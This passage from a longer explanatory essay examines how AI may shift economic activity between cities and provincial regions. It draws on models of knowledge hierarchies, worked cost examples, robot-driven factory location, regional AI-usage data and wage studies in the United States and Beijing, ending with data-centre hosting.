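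AI could also shorten the wait for standardisation. Skilled workers have usually worked out how to apply a new technology, but AI might do this for itself, an observation Appel and colleagues credit to Korinek. A small-town firm would then need fewer specialists to benefit from AI.

Transformative AI could remove the last step. Factories moved to poorer places largely because workers there cost less. If AI and robots did most of the work, low wages would attract few firms, and a poor region would need to offer something else, such as cheap land or electricity.

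## Cheap expertise: whether AI weakens the reasons to cluster

Many firms pay high city rents to be near specialists such as lawyers, engineers and consultants. AI may make both communication and knowledge cheaper, with opposite effects on towns that lack these specialists. Cheaper communication helps local firms hire specialists from a distance, which makes the town more dependent on the city, while cheaper knowledge helps firms manage without them, which makes it less dependent.

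### Cheaper communication and cheaper knowledge

*The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) uses the jobs of ambassador and nurse to show that one wave of technology can take decisions away from some people and give them to others. A century ago, an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because asking the government at home took too long. Better communications turned ambassadors into spokespeople who take instructions. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they have the medical information at hand.

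The theory behind the examples treats a firm as a way of sharing out scarce knowledge. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) survey the theory and its uses. A simple version has three parts:

1. Every job brings a problem, and a worker with knowledge *z* can solve a share *z* of problems alone.
2. A worker who is stuck asks an expert. Each question takes up *h* of the expert's time, even if the expert turns out not to know the answer.
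3. An expert has one unit of time, and so can support *n* workers, where *h* × *n* × (1 − *z*) = 1.

Suppose a town has 100 workers, and each has one job with one problem to solve. They solve 60 themselves and send the other 40 to experts in the city, who can solve 30 of them. If each question takes an expert half as long as a job takes a worker, the 40 questions keep 20 experts busy. Easier communication might halve the time each question takes. If knowledge were easier to acquire, the town's workers might solve 80 problems instead of 60.

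| | Before | Cheaper communication | Cheaper knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems the town solves alone | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Questions to the city | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| City experts needed | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Extra problems the experts solve | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Extra problems per expert | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |

In both cases the town needs half as many city experts. When communication improves, each remaining expert adds twice as much as before and can charge for it, and the town still depends on the city as much as it did. When knowledge becomes easier to acquire, the experts add less and the town does more of the valuable work itself.

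Firms would also have less reason to train their workers when asking for help is easy, so the town's 60 might fall. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call the result the "shadow of superstars". The best experts serve more people and earn much more, while those just below them lose work. The two economists think this helps explain why middle wages in the United States fell behind both high and low wages from the late 1980s.

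The same survey describes what happens when cheap communication lets people in a rich country and a poor one form teams. Workers in the poor country get better managers, who make them more productive. But some managers there become workers, and local firms close. Pay among the poor country's workers becomes more unequal. The same could happen between provinces and capitals, and the displaced managers could also move to the capital.

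### What the two technologies did inside companies

Bloom and colleagues tested the theory on about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers phoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without head office approval, and who decided on hiring, new products and sales. The researchers combined the answers with data on each company's software.

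They treated enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which put a company's orders, stocks and finances in one database, as a technology that makes knowledge easier to get, and company intranets as one that makes communication easier. Plant managers in firms with ERP scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on decision-making power than those in firms without it, while managers in firms with an intranet scored about 0.19 lower than those in firms without one. Factory workers had more freedom to set their own pace and tasks in firms that used design and manufacturing software. They had less freedom in firms with intranets, but that result was not statistically significant.

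The opposite signs of the two effects matter more than their sizes because only the knowledge theory predicts them. Both technologies should have given plants more power if computers mainly helped plants coordinate with one another, and less if computers mainly helped head office monitor the plants.

Companies that trust their plant managers may simply be keener to buy ERP, so the researchers also used firms' distance from Walldorf as an instrument. The leading ERP supplier, SAP, started in this German town, and firms closer to it were more likely to use ERP. Distance predicted the use of SAP's systems but not those of its rivals, which suggests that it did not reflect a general taste for such software. The estimated effect of ERP on plant managers' power remained positive. Firms near Walldorf may still delegate more for other reasons, such as local management traditions.

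These results concern plants and head offices, so they bear on regions only where the two are in different places. They also measure plant managers' power rather than pay. The effects are modest. Raising the share of firms with ERP by 20 percentage points would increase plant managers' power by about 0.04 standard deviations, roughly what the researchers would expect from a 38 percent rise in the share of employees with degrees.

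### Adding AI to the model

Older software could only follow rules that someone had written down. AI learns from examples, so it can pick up know-how that people find hard to put into words and that used to spread mainly from person to person. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to the model of workers and experts and find that its effects depend heavily on whether it can only give advice or can also do jobs on its own.

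Suppose AI can solve 85 problems in 100, each solved problem is worth 1, and a question takes half as long as a job. A worker who could solve only 20 problems alone asks AI about the other 80.

- **AI that only gives advice.** The model assumes that there is plenty of computing power, so some of it stands idle and using it costs nothing. The worker solves 85 problems and earns 85.
- **AI that can also do jobs.** Computing power now has a price, because it could be earning money elsewhere. In the time it takes to answer 80 questions, AI could have done 40 jobs and solved 34 of them. The worker has to pay 34 for the advice and keeps 51.

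An expert who can solve 99 problems in 100 would gain more from autonomous AI than from AI that only gives advice. This expert could supervise about 13 AI agents and help with the problems they cannot solve. After paying for the agents, the expert would earn about 187, compared with 99 for working alone. The economy also produces more with autonomous AI, so a government that limited AI to giving advice would make wages more equal but reduce output.

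Autonomous AI can leave the least knowledgeable workers worse off than before. If it is only as good as an ordinary worker, the best experts switch from helping human workers to supervising AI, and the least knowledgeable workers get worse help. If it is as good as an expert, these workers gain because AI gives them better help than they had.

Ide and Talamàs point out that the same AI may match an ordinary worker in a rich economy and an expert in a poorer one. In the rich economy it pushes people out of routine work and into solving hard problems, while in the poorer one it takes over the hard problems and pushes people into routine work. If the same holds across regions, AI could improve the advice people get in a provincial town while lowering the status of its accountants and engineers.

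A poorer place could not easily protect itself by refusing AI. Ide and Talamas (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, model a rich economy that sells problem-solving and an emerging one that does routine knowledge work. In their model, banning autonomous AI in the emerging economy alone does little for its lower-skilled workers and harms its most knowledgeable people, probably because firms in the rich economy can still use AI for the routine work they used to send abroad.

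### A uniform price replaces most labour where wages are high

An AI subscription costs about the same in a capital city as in a village, while the cost of an employee varies. Earlier information technology (IT) also cost about the same everywhere. Smith (2026), in *IT investment and the earnings distribution*, reports research by Eeckhout, Hedtrich and Pinheiro, who used data on IT spending at more than 200,000 American workplaces in 2015. They found that firms in expensive cities spent more on IT per worker, and that routine office jobs such as bookkeeping and data entry had declined faster there. These jobs made up a larger share of work in expensive cities than in cheap ones in 1990, but a smaller share by 2015.

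The size of the response depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how readily firms swap workers for technology. The amount of IT per worker changes in proportion to

(wage ÷ price of IT)^*σ*

The researchers estimated *σ* at 2.5 for routine office jobs and 0.87 for non-routine ones such as scientists and engineers, so higher wages lead firms to replace routine workers with IT more readily than scientists. If wages are 20 percent higher in a city than in a town, IT costs the same, and firms are otherwise alike, city firms will use about 58 percent more IT per routine worker but only 17 percent more per scientist. Their IT spending relative to wages will be 31 percent higher for routine work and about 2 percent lower for science.

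Big cities did not become poorer as a result, since cheaper computing also helped the large business-services firms that cluster there. In the researchers' model, falling IT prices account for about 30 percent of the relative decline in routine office jobs, so most of the decline had other causes. Hedtrich expects AI's effects to be particularly strong in expensive cities too. Whether AI would hurt those cities depends on which jobs it replaces. If AI can do the work of scientists and lawyers, the 0.87 figure would no longer apply, and expensive cities would have the most to lose.

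### Buyers and sellers of expertise

Suppose three places each need one hour of expert work. In the city, an expert charges 100. One town has its own expert, who charges 60. A more remote town has none and pays 120, which is 100 for the city expert plus 20 for travel. An AI company then offers the same work for 50 anywhere.

| | Cost before | Customers save | Local experts lose | Net change for the place |
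|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100 | 50 | 200 | −150 |
| Town with an expert | 60 | 10 | 60 | −50 |
| Town without an expert | 120 | 70 | 0 | +70 |

The city's experts lose 200 because they lose both their local customer and the one in the remote town. The remote town gains most because it bought expertise but never sold any. The other town loses overall because its expert already charged little, so its customers save only 10 while the expert loses 60. Towns that depend on low-cost office work, such as call centres and back offices, are in this position.

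The AI company receives 150, and where that money goes depends on who owns the company. The losses in the table assume that the experts find no other work. If they do, the town with an expert gains overall once its expert earns more than 50 an hour, and the city gains once its experts earn more than 75.

The experts could also cut their prices to 50. The town's expert would then lose 10 and the customer would gain 10, so no income would leave the town. The city's experts would keep their local customer but not the remote one, because their price with travel would be 70.

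If AI cost 70 instead of 50, the city and the remote town would still switch to it, but the town with its own expert would not. A uniform price therefore affects places where expertise is expensive or hard to get first. AI might also help the town's expert do work that only city experts could do before, and the town could then gain from AI by selling to the city.

### The argument that AI erodes the advantage of cities

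Goff, who reviews research on how cities grow, argues that AI differs from the telephone and the internet because people can learn from it with nobody at the other end. Goff expects this to spread activity out. The argument goes as follows:

1. Cities are productive partly because people there learn from one another.
2. AI gives people the same knowledge anywhere.
3. Firms and workers will therefore see less reason to pay for a city location.

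The first premise matches Davis and Dingel's theory of cities, but evidence from France casts doubt on how much workers learn from being in a city. *There's Nothing in the Air* (Adenbaum, Babalievsky and Jungerman 2025) examines why wages grow faster in bigger French cities. About 80 percent of the difference disappeared after accounting for workers' firms and co-workers. Among people who stayed in the same job, 94 percent disappeared, and the rest was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Workers in big cities also changed jobs more often, which helped them move up. If the advantage of cities lies mostly in better employers and more job offers, AI does not substitute for it. Some of the measured effect of firms and co-workers may still be learning, because good co-workers are also good teachers.

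For the second premise, Goff cites a study of about 5,000 customer support agents. Access to an AI assistant raised their productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, but barely helped experienced agents. The assistant seems to have passed on what the experienced agents knew, which is what a city is supposed to do for newcomers. But these agents were learning answers that somebody already had, and finding new ones may be different. Goff also cites an analysis of 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications in which remote teams were less likely than in-person teams to make breakthroughs.

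The third premise has the least support so far. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) finds that the jobs most exposed to AI stayed clustered in the city's three main business districts after the release of ChatGPT, and may have become more clustered. But the study covers one city over a few years, and firms can take decades to move.

Goff predicts that if output per person varies with city population *N* as *N*^*β*, then *β* will fall by at least 0.01 between 2025 and 2035. Most estimates of *β* lie between 0.05 and 0.10. With a *β* of 0.07, a city ten times the size of another produces about 17 percent more per person, and with 0.06 about 15 percent more. So Goff could be right and big cities would still keep most of their lead. The forecast does not cover the case where AI replaces people in all economically relevant work.

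### The argument that AI strengthens leading places

The opposite argument starts from who is best placed to use AI.

**The best experts and firms are already in the leading places.** *Cognitive Hubs and Spatial Redistribution* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Schwartzman, 2026) finds that large US cities have a disproportionate and growing share of non-routine cognitive jobs. *Intangible capital and agglomeration economies* (Leknes, Rattso and Stokke, 2025) finds that the gains from city size are strong in industries that rely on software and databases. But leading places may not improve the most with AI. *AI and robotics as drivers of China's urban innovation* (Rodríguez-Pose and You, 2026) covers 270 Chinese cities from 2009 to 2019 and finds especially large gains in innovation in cities at or below the technological frontier. The study period ended before generative AI, and the gains are in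 innovation, not income.

**AI lets each expert serve more customers.** The expert with 13 AI agents is an example of this. With AI agents as staff, a top law firm could handle cases that once went to smaller firms in the provinces, another instance of the shadow of superstars. Experts have this advantage only while they know something AI does not. In Ide and Talamàs's model, the most knowledgeable people lose if AI becomes able to solve every problem.

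**The extra income stays where the experts are.** In a conversation excerpted in Cowen's *How will AI affect cities and travel?*, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic expects cities with a speciality, such as high-frequency trading in Chicago, to keep benefiting from professionals who gather to swap ideas. Cowen is less sure. AI makes him want to stay at home or travel somewhere very distant, and a 35-minute drive into Washington now appeals to him less. If many experts felt the same, they could keep their city clients and spend their incomes elsewhere.

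The people who build AI are the clearest winners in this argument. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), wages grow faster than GDP for workers needed to make AI and fall for workers whom AI can replace. Since AI developers cluster in a few places, those places would gain even if AI had no other effect on geography.

Each argument could hold for a different kind of work. A remote town might stop paying a city accountant for routine tax returns and start paying a more distant, AI-assisted firm for complicated ones. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the work the town pays for can be done by AI, and on how much better than AI the best human experts remain.

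### Which precedents fit AI

| | High-speed rail | Broadband | Electricity | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs local infrastructure | A station | A line or mast | A power line | Only an internet connection |
| Price | Rises with distance | Similar where available, but costly to build in remote places | Varies, and rural lines are costly | About the same everywhere |
| Skills needed to gain | Few for passengers | Many | Some, plus money for wiring and appliances | Few to start, more to reorganise a firm |
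| People have to move | They travel | No | No | No |
| Speed of spread | Decades | Years | Decades to reach farms | A few years |
| Owners | Mostly governments and national companies | Telephone and cable companies | Utilities, some of them local | A few large companies, often far away |

**Local infrastructure.** Broadband is the closest precedent, because a place that already has a connection needs nothing more to use AI. Among places affected by high-speed rail, the towns that got a station are more relevant than the counties the trains bypassed, which offer little evidence about AI. A station exposed a town's firms to competitors from the big city.

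Office computing is the closest precedent for AI in price and distance, since it also cost about the same everywhere and replaced routine workers most where wages were high. Rail is a poor match because it lowers the cost of distance without eliminating it, and towns can lose most when that cost falls only part of the way. When AI does a task alone, the distance to an expert stops mattering at once. When a task still needs a human expert, AI may cut the cost of distance only partly, so activity could still drain away from towns.

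Broadband raised wages mainly where people had the skills to use it, but AI may be easier to use. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates a model in which AI simplifies tasks, so less skilled workers can do jobs that were closed to them. In its middle scenario, the ratio of 90th to 10th percentile wages falls by 24 percent and average wages rise by 28 percent. When the model also accounts for less skilled workers finding AI harder to adopt, the ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. Low skills therefore still limit the size of the gain, as they did with broadband, but have less effect on who gets it. A region with many low-skilled workers could become more equal internally without becoming much richer if those workers are slow to adopt AI.

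People can use AI where they live, as they could with electricity and broadband. But AI is spreading faster than they did, which leaves workers less time to retrain before it affects their jobs. Electricity is a better guide to how long firms may take to reorganise around AI than to how quickly people start using it.

**Ownership.** None of the three is a good match. A government can usually regulate the railway or power lines on its own territory, but the company that supplies its AI may be in another country. The number of suppliers also matters. Jackson and Kanik find that a monopolist would charge more for AI and slow its spread, so wages would change less and total output would be lower. In the three-place example, a single AI company with no costs would earn 150 by charging everyone 50, but almost 200 by charging just under 100, because the city and the remote town would still buy.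 The city's customers would then save almost nothing, and the town's expert would keep the job. Ide and Talamàs assume instead that competition makes AI available to all firms on equal terms.

### Robots and factory location

Chatbots can replace advice but not manual work such as sewing. Fang, Tao and Li (2026) argue in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* that capable robots would change where factories go. Energy and closeness to customers would matter more than labour costs in choosing a site, and small factories would become viable. Factories without people could also go where the climate suits machines, such as dry, sunny places with few inhabitants.

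The argument about size rests on the smallest batch worth making:

smallest batch = (fixed cost + cost of switching products) ÷ (price − running cost per unit)

Suppose a factory has a fixed cost of 1,000, spends 9,000 on reprogramming its machines for a new product, and earns 10 per unit after running costs. It needs to make 1,000 units to break even. If robots could learn a new product at almost no cost, about 100 units would be enough.

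When small plants are cheaper, firms can produce near their customers, the "backyard capitalism" that economies of scale normally prevent. In the earlier example of a firm with 80 customers in the core and 20 in the periphery, the firm closed its periphery plant when shipping cost 3 a unit. Suppose robots make production cost 10 a unit in both places and halve the cost of a plant to 50. Serving everyone from two plants now costs 1,100, and serving them from a single core plant costs 1,110, so the firm keeps its periphery plant. If a plant still cost 100, the firm would close the periphery plant, and the periphery could not win production back with lower wages because wages would no longer affect production costs.

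Automation would probably free factories from needing workers nearby only at a late stage. A factory that automates 70 percent of its tasks still needs parking, shifts and a local supply of workers for the rest. Fang and colleagues guess that factories can choose a location without regard to labour only when robots can do 90 to 98 percent of the tasks, depending on the industry. Reliability also has to be very high. If each of 50 stations on a line works 99 percent of the time, the whole line completes a cycle without a failure only about 60 percent of the time. At 99.99 percent per station, it does so 99.5 percent of the time.

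The authors work at a robotics company, and they assume how costs respond to better robots instead of estimating it from data. They also say little about suppliers, which can keep factories together even when wages do not matter. Robots should also spread more slowly than software. Ide and Talamàs note that companies can upgrade AI on all their computers at once, but a physical machine suits the place and task it was built for, so old and new robots will work side by side.

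Low-wage regions that depend on factory work have the most to lose if the argument is right. Fang and colleagues give the example of garment factories, which are in Bangladesh mainly because sewing needs human hands. Regions close to customers or with cheap energy could gain factories, but few jobs.

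## Use, exposure and gain: what regional data on AI show so far

Data on AI and regions now exist, but they measure three different things that people often treat as one:

- **Use** is how much the people and firms in a place use AI.
- **Exposure** is the share of a place's work that AI could do or change, whether or not anyone there uses it.
- **Gain** is the rise in a place's income or output that AI caused.

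A place can score high on one measure and low on another. A town with many call centres is highly exposed to AI even if nobody there uses it. If the city firms that hire those call centres switch to AI, use rises in the city and income falls in the town.

### How evenly Americans use AI

The AI company Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, which tracks what people do with its model Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic added data on where users are. The index scores each place by dividing the place's share of all Claude use by its share of working-age people. Denmark scores 2.1, so Danes use Claude about twice as much as expected for the country's working-age population.

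The next two editions came out in January 2026, with data from November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and in March, with data from February (Anthropic, 2026).

| Share of use, adjusted for population | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten heaviest-using US states | 40 percent | 38 percent |
| Twenty heaviest-using countries | 45 percent | 48 percent |
| Forecast time until US states use Claude equally | 2 to 5 years | 5 to 9 years |

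The top ten US states still account for nearly 40 percent of population-adjusted Claude use. If Americans used Claude equally everywhere, any ten states would account for about 20 percent.

The forecast assumes that every state's index moves towards 1 at a steady rate:

new index = (index three months earlier)^*β*

A *β* of 1 would mean no convergence. Anthropic estimated a *β* of about 0.77 from the change between August and November 2025. At that rate, a state with an index of 2 would drop to about 1.7 after three months and 1.1 after two years. Anthropic uses a *β* of 0.99 for the important technologies of the twentieth century, which would leave the same state at 1.4 after 17 years.

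One more quarter of data roughly doubled the forecast, and a rough calculation shows why it is so unstable. The top ten states' excess over an equal share fell from 20 points to 18. If it kept falling by a tenth each quarter, nine-tenths of it would be gone in about five and a half years. But the published shares are rounded, so the true fall could be from 1 to 3 points, and the time needed could be from three and a half to eleven years.

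The states may be converging more slowly than the index suggests. Sampling errors alone can look like convergence, because a small state with an unusually low reading in one sample will probably have a higher one in the next. The formula also assumes that all states will end up using Claude equally, although their workforces differ. The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in use between states. A state with twice the share of these workers uses Claude about 28 percent more per person, and that gap may last.

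Programmers are also moving from the Claude website to tools that connect through Anthropic's developer interface, and the state figures do not count use of those tools. The share of website conversations about computing and mathematical work has fallen by 18 percent since August 2025. If programmers in Virginia or Washington state make this switch, their states' measured use falls even if they are using AI more.

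The kind of use matters as well, because differences between states in personal use could shrink without any change in what their firms produce. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent of the total between November and February, partly because new users asked about sports, shopping and home repairs.

People who started early may also keep an advantage. Those who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful, or about 4 points after accounting for task, country and other differences. People may learn by using AI, in which case places that adopted it early would stay ahead for a while after use evens out. Or the people who joined early and stayed may already have been better at this kind of work.

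### Other counts of who uses AI

One company's customers may not represent everyone who uses AI. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any part of their work in the past two weeks. Wink (2026) reports in *The cities using AI the most aren't the ones building it* that the share answering yes rose from 17.2 to 24.6 percent in ten months, and rose in 22 of the 24 large metropolitan areas with earlier figures. Denver and Phoenix led with about 36 percent each, followed by Washington, DC, with 34.8 percent. San Francisco was in the middle, and New York and Los Angeles were near the bottom.

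The survey measures the share of firms that use AI, not how much they use it, which limits the apparent good news for places outside the technology hubs. A city where 10 banks use AI all day and 90 corner shops never do would score 10 percent, while a town where 30 out of 100 builders sometimes ask a chatbot to draft a quote would score 30 percent. The ranking also covers only big metropolitan areas, so it cannot show whether rural places are catching up.

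Microsoft's county figures suggest that AI adoption is much lower in rural counties than elsewhere. *How AI is fueling digital divide* (Joslyn, 2026), a newspaper column, reports that adoption is highest in large metropolitan areas and college towns. In Kansas, the rate is 57.2 percent in Douglas County, the eighth-highest in the country, and 36.5 percent in Johnson County, part of a large metropolitan area. The ten lowest counties are all rural, with rates well below 15 percent. Student use may explain part of the gap, since four of the top five Kansas counties have major universities.

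All three sources show that AI use is spreading and that it is uneven. They differ on which places lead because one counts a single company's conversations, another counts firms of any size, and the third measures adoption by county.

### Differences between countries

Countries' Claude use per person closely follows their GDP per person. In January, Anthropic found no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away, but the February figures showed slightly more concentration. The figures are not global because they exclude China, where Anthropic does not operate.

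People in poorer countries may also use AI differently. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to data on how they used Claude. Users in high-income countries gave lower estimates of the share of their work that AI could do, by about 10 percentage points. Users in poorer countries were also more worried about job losses. The survey reached regular Claude users, about 30 percent of whom worked in computing or mathematics, so they represent a small and unusual part of each country's workforce.

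One explanation is that workers in poorer countries do more tasks that AI can take over completely. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Bank estimate that AI complements tasks in about 10 percent of jobs in East Asia and the Pacific, compared with about 30 percent in advanced economies. Poorer countries could therefore come to use AI as much as richer ones and still gain less from it.

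### Putting a value on the time AI saves

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), used the Anthropic data to estimate what AI use is worth. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They took conversations that Anthropic's software had matched to work tasks, such as modifying a computer program.
2. They used estimates of how long each task takes with and without AI. Modifying a program takes about 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it. Answering a customer's question takes about 21 minutes without AI and 3 with it.
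3. They valued the time saved at the wages that people in that occupation earn in that country.
4. They scaled up the result, since Claude is only one of many AI products.

The total is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of the combined GDP of the 86 countries in the main sample. It ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about the scaling.

Fan and Nguyen warn that this is not an estimate of extra GDP. A worker who saves three hours may produce more, go home early or lose the job. The time estimates come from an AI model, not from direct measurement. Some of the time was also probably not paid work, because Anthropic's software matched 93 percent of the February conversations to an occupational task even though 42 percent were personal and 12 percent were coursework.

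The paper also measures how concentrated the savings are in well-paid occupations. Its index is 0 if each occupation's share of the savings matches its share of workers, and approaches 1 if a tiny, well-paid group receives all the savings. The United States scores 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98.

Part of this difference comes from the mix of jobs. In the standard version of such an index, a country scores 0.95 if the best-paid 5 percent of workers share all the time savings evenly, and 0.60 if the best-paid 40 percent do. Professionals make up less than 5 percent of Tanzania's workers, so Tanzania would score higher than a rich country even if only professionals used AI in both. The high score still means that farmers, cleaners and shop workers, who are most of Tanzania's workforce, save almost no time.

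The savings are slowly reaching more occupations. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. It was more likely to fall where English is an official language, perhaps because AI models are trained mostly on English text and contain more information about how those countries' institutions work. But Claude's customer base also became more varied during this period, which could lower the index without any change in the wider economy.

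### Why generative AI touches cities more than earlier automation did

Robots and older software mostly replaced routine work, much of it done in factories by people with less education. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, mainly affects office work. According to a study by Brookings, an American research institute, it cannot yet do most of the manual work in manufacturing, construction, the skilled trades and many in-person services. Brookings estimates each county's exposure to generative AI from its mix of occupations.

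Suppose AI could do or change 60 percent of office work and 10 percent of other work. Exposure would then be 35 percent in a city where half the jobs are in offices, and 20 percent in a town where a fifth are. Tran and colleagues cite figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that show a similar gap, with about 32 percent of workers exposed in cities and 21 percent in the countryside.

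Some people conclude from this gap that cities will pull ahead because AI will make their workers more productive, while others expect cities to fall back because AI will replace those workers. The exposure figures fit both predictions because they combine tasks that AI could help with and tasks it could take over.

Which prediction comes true depends partly on how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper. For example, suppose 10 people at a city law office handle 100 contracts a month, and AI halves the time each contract takes. With the same exposure to AI, the office would need 13 people if the lower price raised demand to 260 contracts a month, but only 6 if demand rose to 120.

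Production and employment can also diverge. Oxford Economics' *AI is driving divergent growth trends across US metros* reports that New York, San Francisco and Seattle lead in GDP growth but that their job gains have not kept pace. It also names smaller university cities, such as Madison and Boulder, as strong performers. These cities had other strengths before AI, so their growth alone does not show how much AI contributed.

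### Jobs and wages in American commuting zones

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) covers 722 American commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, from 2010 to 2021. The AI it studies was mostly older technology, such as machine vision, voice recognition and self-driving factory vehicles, so the results provide little evidence about chatbots.

Huang had no records of AI use in each zone, so the paper estimates it from the zone's mix of industries. If 40 percent of a zone's jobs are in an industry where 10 percent of firms use AI, and the other 60 percent are in an industry where 2 percent do, the zone scores 5.2 percent. By the end of the period, zones that scored one standard deviation higher had an employment rate about 1 percentage point lower and average wages 2.3 percent lower, relative to other zones. The losses were mainly in manufacturing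 and low-skilled services and among middle-skilled workers, much as with earlier automation.

A booming local industry might both adopt AI and hire more people, which would hide the harm. Huang therefore used an instrument that combined each zone's industries in 1990 with AI adoption by the same industries in Europe. The result held after accounting for robots and import competition, and when the study period ended in 2019, before the pandemic. Zones with high scores had not already been declining in the same way between 1980 and 2010.

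These are relative losses, so the country could still have gained overall. Huang built a model to estimate the national effect, which includes the extra spending that AI's gains bring to every zone. If AI cuts the cost of the tasks it takes over by 27 percent, then in the model the national employment rate rises by 0.14 points and wages by about 1 percent when one more firm in every thousand adopts it. If AI saves much less, employment and wages both fall, because firms replace workers without making anything much cheaper.

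The estimates are more believable in direction than in size. Business use of AI rose by more than 7 percentage points in ten months, according to the Census figures. If wages rose 1 percent for each additional firm in a thousand that used AI, that increase would have raised American wages by more than 70 percent, which did not happen. The Census Bureau's question covers more kinds of AI than Huang's data did, but this could not account for such a large difference.

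Researchers would ideally measure AI and older automation separately, since AI mostly affects cities and older automation mostly affects factory towns. Tran and colleagues propose giving each region a separate score for each and letting the effects differ between urban and rural places. In their results, AI raises wages, especially in cities, while automation eliminates more jobs in rural areas. But these results come from what they call an illustrative calibration of 120 unnamed regions, so they demonstrate the method and are not evidence about any real country.

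### Wages in Beijing after ChatGPT

*Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* is one of the few studies of places to cover generative AI. It uses almost five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. Five AI models rated how exposed each of 1,605 occupations was. The researchers used these ratings to score 1,383 neighbourhoods by the jobs advertised there in 2018. They compared wages in more and less exposed neighbourhoods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

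After the release, advertised wages fell by about 13 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, relative to less exposed neighbourhoods. The fall was about 17.5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. The 2024 figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether wages were recovering.

The gap between core and periphery narrowed because wages fell in the city's rich business districts, where the most exposed neighbourhoods are, while wages in the least exposed areas held fairly steady. The periphery gained no income from this convergence. The advertisements show where the jobs are, not where the workers live, so a suburb full of commuters may have lost income too.

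The researchers suggest two causes. AI may let less skilled people do work that used to need a degree, and educated people kept competing for jobs in the same districts. From 2018 to 2024, exposure was associated with smaller wage gains, or with losses, where jobs required more education or attracted more competition. Both patterns are highly statistically significant. They appear stronger after ChatGPT's release, but the increase is not statistically significant.

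Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. China's government was then tightening its control of technology companies, many of which are in the same districts. With controls for this, the pandemic and the property slump, the estimate grew slightly. When the exposure scores were shuffled at random 500 times, only two of the shuffles gave a more extreme result. But a second method, based on each neighbourhood's industries, failed the check for parallel trends.

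An effect this large within a year is also surprising because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese companies released their own chatbots to the public only during 2023. Some of the fall probably had other causes that the study did not fully control for.

Evidence from the United States also suggests that AI may affect pay before it affects the number of jobs. Fortune (2026) reports on research by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, who measured exposure by what people use Claude for. They found that workers are losing out through smaller raises, not layoffs. The research compares workers rather than regions, but the effect would be largest in cities if they have more of the affected jobs.

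### Where companies build AI

The development of AI is much more concentrated than its use. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarises estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States received about 72 percent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 percent, and all other countries 18 percent. Three-quarters of the researchers who published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked for employers in the United States or China.

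Wink reports that computing power and capital in the United States remain concentrated in a few corridors, even though business use of AI has spread well beyond them. Many earlier technologies followed the same pattern. The location of computing capacity is a weaker guide to where good jobs are than the location of researchers, because a data centre can be far from the people who use it.

The concentration of AI development also affects how much a region gains from high use. A firm in Denver that pays for AI gains whatever the AI adds to its work, minus the price. Most of that payment goes to companies elsewhere.

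### How much four years can show

Researchers can already detect a change in regional pay as fast as the one in well-off American counties early in the internet boom. If AI had moved wages that quickly everywhere, the effect should be visible soon. The movement of firms will take much longer to measure.

The record on use is even shorter, with Anthropic's comparisons between places covering only the six months from August 2025 to February 2026. The June edition gave no new figures on convergence. In that edition, Anthropic also changed how it collects data, because many people now give Claude long tasks to do on its own instead of chatting with it. Later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

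Huang's data end in 2021 and the Beijing data in 2024, before AI could do many of the long tasks it does now. An estimate of how chatbots affected wages is a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do most of a job alone.

The early data also cannot show whether AI will concentrate gains permanently or concentrate them first and spread them later, because people on both sides expect development to cluster in the early years. Their predictions differ only after the technology has become standard, when well-paid work either starts moving to cheaper places or stays where it is.

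## Hosting: what data centres bring to the places that take them

A region with no AI researchers can still host data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI. They need land and a great deal of electricity, which remote places can sometimes offer cheaply. In 2026 several teams of economists measured what American counties gained from hosting data centres. Most found extra jobs, but they disagree about how many and whether rural counties get them.

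### Why the machines can be far from their users

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, so a question to a data centre 1,000 km away and its answer spend about a hundredth of a second in transit. A chatbot may need several seconds to write the answer. Distance matters even less when a company trains a new model, because no user is waiting.

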